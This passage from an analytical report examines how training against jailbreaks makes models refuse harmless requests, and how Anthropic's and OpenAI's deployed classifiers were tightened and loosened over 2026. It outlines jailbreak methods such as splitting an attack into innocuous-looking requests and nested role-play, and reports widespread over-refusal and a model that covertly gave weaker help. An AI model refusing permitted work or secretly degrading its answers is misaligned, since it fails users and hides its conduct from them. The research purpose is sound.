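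Their harmless examples also leave out the requests that the model was already most likely to refuse, where correction is most needed. To get an answer to train on for each attack-like harmless request, the team sampled four responses and dropped the request if the model refused every time. That removed about 9% of the requests for the larger model. Answers written by people, or by a more willing model, would allow the training to include those requests.

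### Why refusals spread to requests that resemble attacks

The training data often fits more than one rule. Suppose a developer combines reported attacks with a large set of general instructions. The model then sees these combinations of wording and purpose:

| | Harmful purpose | Harmless purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Worded like an attack | Refuse | No examples |
| Worded plainly | Few or no examples | Answer |

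Refusing every request with a harmful purpose and refusing every request worded like an attack both fit this data perfectly. Wording is often easier to detect than purpose, and training on this data does not penalize a model for relying on it. Only harmless requests worded like attacks, which belong in the empty cell at the top right, can distinguish the two rules. Adding more cooking questions and essay requests does not help, because both rules already handle them correctly.

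In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation. They define refusal triggers as the harmless parts of a harmful training example that the model comes to associate with refusing. To find these triggers, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o remove only the harmful content from each attack. For instance, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to get documents out of a filing cabinet legally. They then trained a Llama 3 model that had already been modified to stop it refusing.

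This model refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests before training and all of them after training on attacks alone. When the training also included general harmless instructions, it refused 71%. The team also reworded the requests in three steps, each less similar to the original attack than the last. The refusal rate fell from 71% to 64% after the second step and to 45% after the third, which removed the filing cabinet and left only a general question about obtaining documents from an office. Refusals also fell, from 67% to 32%, in a Llama 2 model trained with a somewhat different method.

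Similarity to the training attacks therefore explains only part of the effect, because the Llama 3 model trained only on attacks still refused 96% of the least similar requests. In the toy model's terms, training on attacks raised the risk scores of requests that resembled them and also seems to have lowered the threshold for everything else. The results of Gupta and colleagues fit this too, since refusals rose by about 60 points on attack-like requests and about 30 on plain ones.

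Xue and colleagues got their most surprising result when they compared two sets of harmless data. One had about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, and the other had only 248 examples made from the refusal triggers. The table gives the results for Llama 3.

| | Before training | Attacks plus 22,000 general examples | Attacks plus 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School math problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
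| Database questions refused | 0.8% | 99% | 5% |
| General chatbot requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1.4% | 8% |

A model that refuses 96% of school math problems has learned something other than the difference between harmful and harmless requests. The matched examples nearly eliminated those refusals with about one ninetieth as much harmless data, because they resembled the attacks. When the team built the harmless examples from the reworded requests instead, refusals of general chatbot requests rose from 21% to 55% and 60%, and the model answered about 4% of harmful requests, down from 8%.

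A commercial developer would probably see smaller effects than these. The team started with a model that hardly refused anything and taught it to refuse nearly everything harmful, which is a much larger change than fixing one jailbreak. They also counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can count a cautious answer as a refusal. The results also depended on the training method. With reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses instead of having the model imitate given ones, the general examples led to no refusals of math problems, but the model still refused 98% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Matched examples lowered this to 57%, but the model then answered 25% of harmful SORRY-Bench requests, up from 8%.

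The wording of the refusals in the training data also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) took 256 safety examples published by Bianchi and colleagues and split each refusal into a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of what was wrong with the request. They trained models on the phrase, the explanation, or both. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on both answered 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while one trained only on the explanations answered 71%. For a Mistral model, the figures were 49% and 75%.

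The explanations seem to help because they differ from one request to the next. A stock phrase is the same for counterfeiting and burglary, so the model can learn to produce it in response to surface features that the prompts share. The model has to take account of what the user asked for to write an explanation that names counterfeiting. When Kim and Kim replaced these specific explanations with general remarks about "this kind of behavior", the Llama model answered 66% of XSTest prompts, down from 80%. Removing the stock phrase made the models only slightly less safe. They answered 6% of the prompts in one set of malicious instructions, up from 2% or less, but resisted jailbreaks about equally well with and without the phrase.

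### What happens as training continues

All these experiments compare a model before and after a single round of training on a fixed set of attacks, but real attackers adapt to new defenses. Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) simulates this within one training run. It keeps a pool of 180 attacks and, at each step, adapts eight of them to the current model using GCG, an automated search method. The model is trained to avoid the harmful answers and to refuse, but it is also trained on ordinary conversations.

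Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, applied R2D2 to Mistral-7B, a small open model, and saved copies at several points during training. They tested each copy against the same stored set of attacks, and three of the copies against new attacks designed specifically for them. They also asked 60 ordinary questions and had people judge the answers.

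| Training step | Stored attacks that succeed | New GCG attacks that succeed | XSTest prompts refused | Ordinary answers rated clearly helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | not tested | 100% | not tested |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66% | 15% |
| 500 | 25% | 61.3% | 23% | 25% |

At step 50 the model resisted every attack because it was useless. It refused every XSTest prompt, and none of its answers to ordinary questions was even partly helpful. By step 500 it was more useful, but most of the new attacks worked. The model was not both hard to attack and willing to answer most harmless requests at any tested step. The attack training left some protection against the stored attacks. At step 500, 58% of the stored attacks succeeded against a comparison model trained only on ordinary conversations, but that model refused just 8% of the XSTest prompts.

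False refusals fell here even though new attacks kept arriving, so R2D2 did not only make the model stricter. One likely reason is that every step also includes ordinary conversations, which push the model back toward answering, but Lan and colleagues did not test this by leaving those conversations out. The result shows that a loop of attacks and training can end up too permissive as well as too strict. Stopping at step 50 would have led to the opposite conclusion from stopping at step 500.

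At step 250, stored attacks succeeded 3.5% of the time, while new attacks succeeded 41.5% of the time. A team that tests each update only against its archive of past jailbreaks could therefore think that the added false refusals had come with a nearly secure model, when the model had mostly become resistant to old attacks.

Lan and colleagues then changed the model's internal activity to see what controls its refusals. Removing a small set of directions from that activity at step 500 cut the success of stored attacks from 25% to zero, but raised refusals of XSTest prompts from 23% to 97%. It also lowered the share of ordinary answers rated at least partly helpful from 87% to 38%. The same directions affected both kinds of refusal, which suggests that the training had not given the model a separate way to recognize harmful purposes. The evidence comes from one model and one training run, so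 a different model or a longer run might do better.

### A defense that writes a rule after each successful attack

A defense can also learn from attacks without retraining. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) presents one that stores written rules. When an attack succeeds, a language model describes the method behind it and adds a rule to a list, for example to refuse requests that use nested role-play to obtain harmful instructions. A classifier decides whether each new request uses a known method, some other method, or none. The system applies at most two relevant rules and answers normally if no rule applies.

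The system is designed to add rules to its list only after successful attacks. Harmless requests and correct refusals leave the list unchanged. The system discards duplicates and keeps at most four rules for each method, but it has no procedure for removing a rule that blocks harmless requests.

On Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, the system cut the share of attacks that obtained a harmful answer from 57% to 1.4% for a method that hides requests in code, and from 27% to 1.1% for one that rewrites requests and nests them in other tasks. The increase in false refusals was small compared with the increases in the retraining experiments. The system refused 3.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts when its list was empty and 9.6% after it had processed four families of attacks. If Hu and Hooi used all 250 of XSTest's harmless prompts, refusals rose from 9 to 24.

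Hu and Hooi's measurements suggest that their defense refuses more harmless requests as it accumulates rules, although they conclude that it does not. The classifier sometimes mistakes harmless phrases such as "kill a process" or "execute a plan" for attacks, and they attribute this to its accuracy rather than to the growing list. But a mistaken label does no damage while the list is empty, because there is no rule to apply. Once the list contains rules, the same mistake can lead to a refusal. Each new attack method also gives the classifier another label that it can wrongly assign to a harmless request. A more accurate classifier would reduce the problem.

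XSTest is also an easy test for this defense, because its prompts are short questions with alarming words, while the rules describe the form of an attack, such as layered stories or requests hidden in code. Such rules are most likely to affect novelists who write stories within stories and programmers who ask for help decoding text. The attack-like harmless requests that Gupta and colleagues used would be a better test and might well produce a higher rate of false refusals. Two measurements are also too few to show whether false refusals level off after four families of attacks or continue to rise with the fifth.

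### Repeated rounds of attack and repair

Few studies record false refusals after each of several updates. *Enmo Safety* (2026) does so for a defense made up of filters and written instructions placed around Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. A second AI system attacked the defense and proposed changes to it over seven rounds. A change took effect only if it passed a check on a fixed set of test cases.

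The defense became less strict. At first, it refused 33.3% of the harmless requests in the test and gave unsafe responses in 1.1% of cases. The check accepted two changes. One told the model not to refuse requests on vague legal grounds if they fell outside the listed categories of harm. This cut false refusals to 26.7% and left unsafe responses at 1.1%. The other told the model to treat the tools and accounts in its instructions as available in a test environment. This cut unsafe responses to zero and left false refusals unchanged. The check rejected two other changes because they would have raised unsafe responses to 2.2% and 3.3%.

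This counts against the idea that repeated updates must increase false refusals, but the defense started out blocking nearly every attack in the test and refusing a third of the harmless requests, so most of the room for improvement was on the harmless side. The test also had only about 90 cases, so an unsafe rate of 1.1% means a single response. The check at first rejected the first of the two successful changes because a technical error had removed one test case, and one failure in 89 is a slightly higher rate than one in 90.

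Other researchers automate the whole cycle through self-play, in which an attacking model and a defending model train against each other for many rounds. Whether the defender learns to refuse too much depends on which responses earn a reward. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), a judge scores each response to an attack, and the defender earns the most by refusing or by steering the user toward something safe. With that reward alone, the defender could get a perfect score by refusing every request. *MAGIC* (2026) trains on an equal mix of harmful requests and harmless instructions to protect the model's general abilities.

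OpenAI uses self-play on a much larger scale against prompt injections, which are malicious instructions planted in what an AI agent reads. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) reward the defending model for resisting the attack and for completing its original task. An agent that stops work whenever it sees something suspicious therefore loses part of its reward. This solution suits prompt injection because every attack comes with a legitimate task. When a user simply asks for a nerve agent recipe, there is no harmless task to complete, so the developer has to supply separate harmless requests to get the same effect.

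How refusals spread can also depend on the model. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a single model plays both attacker and defender. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attacker refused about 25% of its instructions to write attacks. This did not happen with Qwen models, probably because the Llama model already tended to refuse too much before self-play began. The same attack training may therefore have larger side effects on a model that starts out cautious.

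### How far these results apply to deployed defenses

Most of the retraining experiments use models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. The effect is probably weaker in larger models. The 8-billion-parameter model of Gupta and colleagues kept more of its willingness to answer than their 3-billion-parameter model, and the largest preference models of Bai and colleagues were the least sensitive to the balance of the data. Training on attacks alone is therefore likely to increase false refusals in a larger model too, but not necessarily by 60 points.

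Anthropic found a smaller effect when it tested a classifier update, which raised false positives on difficult biology questions by 3.6 points. The comparison is rough because Anthropic tested a classifier on biology questions, while the retraining experiments tested a model's trained refusals on role-play. None of those experiments used a separate classifier, but the ambiguity between wording and purpose would affect one in the same way if its training data had the same gap.

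Commercial developers also rarely train on attacks alone, so the results from mixed training data are closer to normal practice. But general harmless data helped little in Xue and colleagues' experiments unless it resembled the attacks. Adding thousands of ordinary conversations to a training set may therefore not solve the problem, and the composition of that data is a better guide than its quantity to whether a model will still refuse harmless requests.

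The biggest gap is the lack of experiments on repeated updates. Bianchi and colleagues trained each model from the same starting point with a different amount of safety data, so none of their models faced attacks designed against it. R2D2 did adapt its attacks, but only within a single run that also included ordinary conversations to balance them. After a real update, the attacks that still work are worded differently from the ones in the training data. Training on those attacks would make the model refuse another group of harmless requests, unless it had already learned to recognize harmful purposes in general. The existing experiments do not show which of these happens over ten or twenty updates.

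An experiment could test, at moderate cost, whether training only on attacks makes a model refuse more harmless requests. Researchers would attack a model, retrain it on whatever succeeded, and run the same harmless requests through it each time. They would repeat this cycle at least ten times from several random starting points. A parallel series would add matched harmless examples in every round. If false refusals rose steadily in the first series and stayed level in the second, that would be strong evidence that refusals do increase with repeated attack-only training and that the missing harmless examples cause the increase.

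## What happened when AI companies tightened and loosened deployed filters

No experiment has yet followed a defense through ten or twenty updates, but Anthropic publicly announced five changes to Claude Fable 5's filters in the five months after launching the model in June 2026. It expected the first two to increase false refusals. The other three reduced the number of blocks.

| Date in 2026 | What set off the change | Change | Effect on harmless requests |
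|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Decision to release the model early | Launch with broad classifiers | Many false refusals, as Anthropic expected |
| June 10 | Public criticism | Visible fallback in place of a hidden safeguard | More false refusals expected |
| June 30 | A bypass report and a government order | New cybersecurity classifier | More false refusals in routine coding |
| August 7 | Plans made at launch | New biology rules and classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
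| September 1 | Customer feedback and a new model | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users |
| November 9 | A new model | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks |

### A strict launch and a hidden safeguard

Anthropic said on launch day that its safeguards were stricter than ideal. Requests the classifiers flagged, mostly about hacking, biology or chemistry, went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. This happened in under 5% of sessions, including both correct and false flags.

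A count of sessions that fell back to a weaker model doesn't show how long each fallback lasted. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back can set off the same classifier again, because the original message is still in the conversation. The classifiers also read files and search results, so a user may not know what set them off.

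Outside tests produced very different numbers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. In a small test published under the name seconds0, the classifier blocked 43 of 120 multiple-choice exam questions, or 36%. It blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on high-school mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

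The classifier clearly made little distinction between school biology and virology, which fits Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 would fall back on most biology and chemistry requests. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to show that the classifier was stricter on school biology. The figures of 5%, 8%, 36% and nearly 100% can all be right because each comes from a different mix of requests.

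Security researchers also complained that simple tasks such as analyzing code set off the filters, according to *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. But the loudest criticism concerned a defense that users could not see. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the model deliberately gave weaker help with building advanced AI systems without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's system card, the long safety document that accompanies a release, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Within about a day, the company apologized and promised to make the safeguard visible.

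Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). In another part of the statement, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic warned that visible safeguards would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved.

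In this case, complaints from users made a defense stricter. An attacker who is notified that a request was blocked also learns which wording failed, so the company has to block more widely to stop people from finding a gap by trial and error. But hiding the safeguard had cut off nearly all reports of false refusals, which would put r in the toy model close to zero. Nobody outside the company could check whether false positives were as rare as it said. Making the safeguard visible probably increased false refusals at first, but it also gave users a way to get them reduced later.

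### A bypass, an export order and a new classifier

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. The government had learned of the Amazon researchers' technique for using Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

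Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Many, including Opus 4.8 and two models from other companies, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The company concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, which Fable 5 blocked as part of its safety margin. It still trained a new classifier against the technique, and the government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them.

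If Anthropic's tests were right, the update probably prevented very little harm. Requests blocked by the new classifier fall back to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8's own filters stop the request, someone using the reported technique gets much the same help as before. The update's main benefit was that Fable 5 became available again on July 1, but programmers got more false refusals. Three days later, the Russian article *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру* ("They expected a breakthrough and got censorship"; Antipov, 2026) reported that the updated model was blocking programmers' requests that posed no real threat.

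There is a reasonable case for the fix. A technique that gets past a classifier in one place might get further in another, and Anthropic had only a few weeks to find out whether this one would. Anthropic may also have been unable to persuade the government with test results alone.

But a safety margin can limit the damage from jailbreaks without growing only if the company tolerates some intrusions into it. Anthropic describes minor jailbreaks as those that reach into the margin but not the harmful requests behind it, and it classified every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor. If the company responds to each intrusion with retraining that also blocks nearby requests, the margin grows with every report, even those it considers minor.

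### How the filters became looser

Anthropic first loosened the filters on August 7, 59 days after the launch, when it finished revising the biology classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could now interpret lab results, discuss symptoms and help with biology coursework, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. This change shows that the filters did not only tighten. The loosening took more than three times as long as the June fix, though, even though the company had promised on the first day to reduce false positives.

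In each announcement, Anthropic gave a number for the improvement but described the downside only in words. In June, it reported a block rate of over 99% for the reported technique but said only that the classifier flagged harmless coding requests "more often". In August, it gave the 85% figure and said that the revised classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful biology and dual-use biology (research with both beneficial and dangerous uses). Neither announcement gives both error rates, so outsiders can't tell how much of either change came from a better classifier and how much from a different level of strictness.

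Anthropic loosened its cybersecurity classifier on September 1, when Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5 as its leading public model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 predicts significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, before the stricter June 30 classifier. If that prediction is right, the September update more than reversed the June increase in false positives, which had affected programmers for about two months.

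Part of the drop came from a rule change. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, which is mostly defensive work. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need because they often have no source code. If the Amazon researchers worked with source code, then in September Anthropic began to permit much of what it had treated as a bypass in June. Outside testers got Fable 5.1 to identify vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, and Anthropic noted that its policy allowed this.

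The classifier also made fewer mistakes on work that the old rules had already allowed. Anthropic collected cybersecurity sessions from two older models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, and compared how often different classifiers blocked them. Fable 5.1's classifier blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's and Sonnet 5's. Because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than earlier models, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for it than for Opus 5.

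The company tested whether the looser classifier still resisted attacks by using an automated attacker that could send up to 400 messages per task. The attacker could see when the classifier blocked it and could rewind the conversation to try something else. Its tasks included building ransomware and stealing data. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5.

A contractor, Trajectory Labs, also spent about 74 hours on attacks and reported 11 possible breaks. One consisted of finding and patching a vulnerability. In the other ten, the testers split an attack into requests that each looked like ordinary defensive or educational work. Six of these produced no working exploit, and the other four needed a second, weaker model to supply the critical steps.

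A classifier could stop such attacks only by refusing some of the ordinary requests or recognizing the pattern across conversations. Anthropic classed the individual requests as permitted and said that less capable models could probably do the same unaided. The system card mentions no new block in response. In June, the company had also found that weaker models could do the same, but it had tightened the classifier anyway. One difference is that in September no government order was keeping the model off the market.

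The next reduction came with Fable 5.2 in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

Together with the earlier figures, these imply that cybersecurity blocks have fallen by about 84% since the summer and biology blocks by about 91%. These estimates are rough, because the September cybersecurity figure counted interventions per session and applied to only some users. The figures also include correct blocks. Some security professionals may also have stopped using Fable, since *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Anthropic had recently expanded the programs that give vetted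 organizations access to Mythos. Still, reductions this large, with no reported loss of robustness, very likely include a large fall in false refusals.

On its help page for the Fable models, which covers Fable 5.2, Anthropic still tells users to expect high fallback rates on routine cybersecurity tasks. Opus 4.6 had no cybersecurity classifier that blocked requests, but Anthropic now runs one on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A programmer therefore gets fewer blocks from Fable than in July but may now encounter them on Opus.

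### How Anthropic handles the two kinds of reports

After the June episode, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily attackers could find it

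The total gives a provisional level. Assessors can then raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they cannot lower it.

The one-way rule helps keep a company from playing down a finding that is bad for business. But the scale measures only what attackers gain, so a finding is no less urgent if the only available fix would block a great deal of ordinary debugging. A high level need not cause false refusals, because the level determines how quickly a company should respond, not how much it should block. It does leave less time to test a fix on harmless requests.

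The scale also discourages overreaction. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond what existing tools can do, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that helped a model find it in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

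By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would probably also have scored CJS-0. If the government had accepted such a scale in June, Anthropic might have had grounds not to block the technique. But the Log4Shell example also shows that jailbreaks become less serious as other tools improve, and the scale doesn't call for removing a block once the reason for it is gone.

Anthropic set up a standing program on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws, to receive cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for testing. People whose requests are wrongly refused can click a feedback button, use a command in the company's coding tool or fill in an appeal form. The company says these reports help it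 narrow the safeguards. However, it has announced no severity scale for false refusals, and no outside body receives the reports.

Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything, so some users pay for false refusals. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It applies to biology, the development of advanced AI models, and distillation (training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities). Anthropic says its false positive rates are lowest in these areas. It therefore has estimates by area, and cybersecurity is not among the lowest, but the help page gives no figures.

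Recorded traffic gives Anthropic one source of evidence that doesn't depend on user complaints. The company keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. Its comparison of defensive coding sessions also started from recorded traffic.

### OpenAI's rerouting of Codex requests

OpenAI had faced a similar problem four months before the Fable 5 launch, when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model was highly capable at hacking, so it treated it as if it were. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then sorts it by risk. OpenAI uses the results to send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model and to track accounts that the monitor flags repeatedly.

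On a deliberately difficult test set, the reasoning model caught 77.8% of risky user prompts, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were actually risky. For the programming model's responses, 88.8% of the risky ones were caught, but only 24.1% of those flagged were risky. So more than three in five flagged prompts and about three in four flagged responses were false alarms. These shares depend on the mix of cases in the test, so they don't apply directly to ordinary traffic. But OpenAI said it had prioritized catching dangerous requests and would sometimes block low-risk use.

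The evidence that OpenAI gathered to improve the monitor came mostly from risky content that the monitor had missed. The system card says the test set included borderline requests and jailbreaks that got past an earlier version, but it doesn't mention harmless requests that an earlier version had wrongly flagged. Human testers also spent 2,151 hours looking for risky content that the monitor failed to block, and experts confirmed 132 of their 279 reports. Other testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six that worked on all the test prompts. OpenAI planned to patch the gaps as it went along. The system card describes no similar search for harmless requests that the monitor blocked.

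Some users had to discover the rerouting for themselves. In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on a forum for programmers, one subscriber reports that Codex slowed down during the day on February 12. The subscriber turned on logging and found that the older GPT-5.2 had answered. The log doesn't include a reason, so it is not clear that a false flag caused the switch. Without the log, though, the subscriber would have had only a vague impression that the tool had changed. OpenAI later made these checks more visible. Its help page covering GPT-5.6 lists messages that tell users when a request needs additional safety checks and offer a faster, less capable model. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* acknowledged that such restrictions had "historically created friction for good-faith work" and introduced a program for verified users.

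False positives continued into the summer. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a personal blog, describes cases from May to July in which Codex interrupted security professionals, system administrators and game designers in their work. On July 9, an update made Codex treat ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as attempts to steal data. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days.

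That is faster than any of Anthropic's loosening steps, probably because the error stopped a routine action right after an update, so the cause was easy to identify. The false flags of the preceding months affected many occupations and tasks and could not be traced to one recent change. If this explanation is right, companies will quickly reverse an update that suddenly breaks something common, while a gradual increase in false refusals can continue for much longer.

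### Refusal rates in system cards

Companies also publish false refusal rates, but these can leave out the defense that causes most false refusals. For the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic tested five models on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects and on harmful prompts. Both sets covered 16 policy areas and seven languages. The company tested the models alone and, when they were available there, on its chat service, which gives them standing instructions in a system prompt.

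| Model | Harmless prompts refused, model alone | Harmless prompts refused, chat service | Harmful prompts that got some help, model alone | Harmful prompts that got some help, chat service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.03% | not available | 2.91% | not available |

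The standing instructions made every tested model slightly more likely to refuse harmless prompts and much less likely to help with harmful ones. For Fable 5.1, they added about one false refusal per 300 harmless prompts and prevented about one harmful answer per 20 harmful prompts.

Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers that guard its deployed models, so the refusal rates in the table don't count harmless prompts that the classifiers block. Fable 5 refused only one in 10,000 harmless prompts in the tests, but its classifier initially blocked almost all biology queries. A biology student could hardly have used the deployed model.

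OpenAI's system card gives refusal rates for several models on one biology test. The questions cover practical laboratory problems in making biological weapons, so a refusal is not necessarily a mistake. GPT-5.1-Codex refused or only partly answered 6% of the questions, GPT-5.2-Codex 0.1% and GPT-5.3-Codex 8.3%, so the rate did not rise steadily from one version to the next. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general model, the rate was 30%.

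Earlier models also became less strict after refusing too much. Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1, both from 2023, became known for refusing harmless questions. In 2024, both companies advertised that the next generation, Llama 3 and Claude 3, did so much less often. The companies had trained most of these refusals into the models, so correcting them meant training again. Ordinary users ran into the refusals often and could easily share examples, which made them much more visible than a block that affects a few specialists.

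### Was the strictness planned, or a way to avoid blame?

One interpretation of the Fable 5 episode is that Anthropic accepted strict filters temporarily so that it could release the model early. It announced at launch that it would reduce false positives, and did so three times in five months, in August, September and November. That makes it hard to argue that the company was stuck in a pattern of only tightening its filters. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends the strict launch on the grounds that the realistic alternative was for everyone to use Opus all the time, rather than Fable without filters.

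The other interpretation is that companies choose whatever exposes them to the least blame. This fits the June 30 update better. Anthropic tightened the classifier against a technique it considered minor, knowing this would block more harmless requests. It was under pressure from a government that had responded to a reported jailbreak by taking the model off the market. No institution with comparable power represented the programmers whose debugging requests the new classifier would block.

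Commercial pressure eventually favored those programmers. The founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents the September changes partly as a response to customer feedback on safeguards. This makes it hard to know whether Anthropic would have kept its promise as quickly without the risk of losing customers. Professional biologists, a much smaller group, still can't use Fable for most of their research. But their work carries the greatest risk of misuse, so the remaining restrictions don't show that Anthropic ignores small groups.

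The two interpretations are compatible. Anthropic planned the strict launch and most of the later loosening, but it did not plan the June increase, and what it had to do to get the model back on the market depended on a government that had seen a jailbreak report. The next widely publicized jailbreak that weaker models can reproduce will be a better test of how much has changed. If the company rates it CJS-0 and leaves the classifier alone, the severity scale will have prevented at least one unnecessary update that would have affected harmless users.

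## What content moderation shows about errors that go unreported

AI companies have had only a few years to see what repeated updates do to their filters, but online platforms have been removing users' posts since the late 1990s, under similar incentives. When a platform leaves up a threat or a pirated film, the victim or copyright owner complains, journalists may write about it, and in some countries a regulator can fine the company. When it removes a harmless post, usually only the author knows. If missing reports make defenses stricter, the effect should be visible on platforms, which publish far more about removals and appeals than AI companies do about refusals.

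### Copyright notices that hardly anyone contests

Section 512 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects online services from liability for their users' copyright infringement if they promptly remove material when a copyright owner sends a notice. A user who disagrees can send a counter-notice, which the service forwards to the owner. If the owner does not sue within ten days, the service restores the material ten to fourteen days after the counter-notice. Removal is much faster, and some large services respond to most notices within minutes.

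Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, investigated how well this works. They surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and senders of notices. With a team of legal researchers, they also checked a random sample from an archive of 108 million removal requests, most about Google's web search. Nearly 30% of the requests were of questionable validity. In about one in 25, the material didn't match the work the sender claimed to own.

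A second sample, from Google's image search, looked worse, with 70% of requests raising serious questions. But one person had sent 53% of all requests in the sample, and those were all probably invalid. Without them, the share of requests raising serious questions would be about 36%.

A questionable request is not always wrong, because the category includes requests that describe the work too vaguely and requests that target uses a court might or might not excuse as fair. Google paid for part of the research but did not see the results before publication.

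Hardly anyone contested the removals. Only one of the services and copyright owners reported more than a handful of counter-notices a year, and some services that handled thousands of notices had received no counter-notices. Most users know little about copyright law and are afraid of being sued by an entertainment company. A counter-notice also gives the other side the user's name and address. One respondent knew of cases in which allegedly abusive ex-husbands had filed copyright complaints to find out where their former wives lived. Some services also worried more about liability for restoring material than about leaving it down.

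The few people who object are not typical of those who were wrongly accused. One copyright owner sent Google nearly 9,000 notices in two years and received seven counter-notices. Two resulted from the owner's administrative errors, and the other five came from Russian or Ukrainian piracy sites that knew the owner wouldn't sue them there. Other users object only when they have more to lose. One service that closes accounts after three notices found that users typically ignored the first two but were much more eager to contest the third.

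More recent data has the same gap. According to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), appeals changed none of the fully automated removals from web search that affected users in the EU in the first half of 2025. The error rate may be low, because Google automates removals mainly for copyright notices from senders with a good record. But the number of changed removals would also be zero if nobody appealed, and US law doesn't require search engines to offer counter-notices.

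### What the success rate of appeals measures

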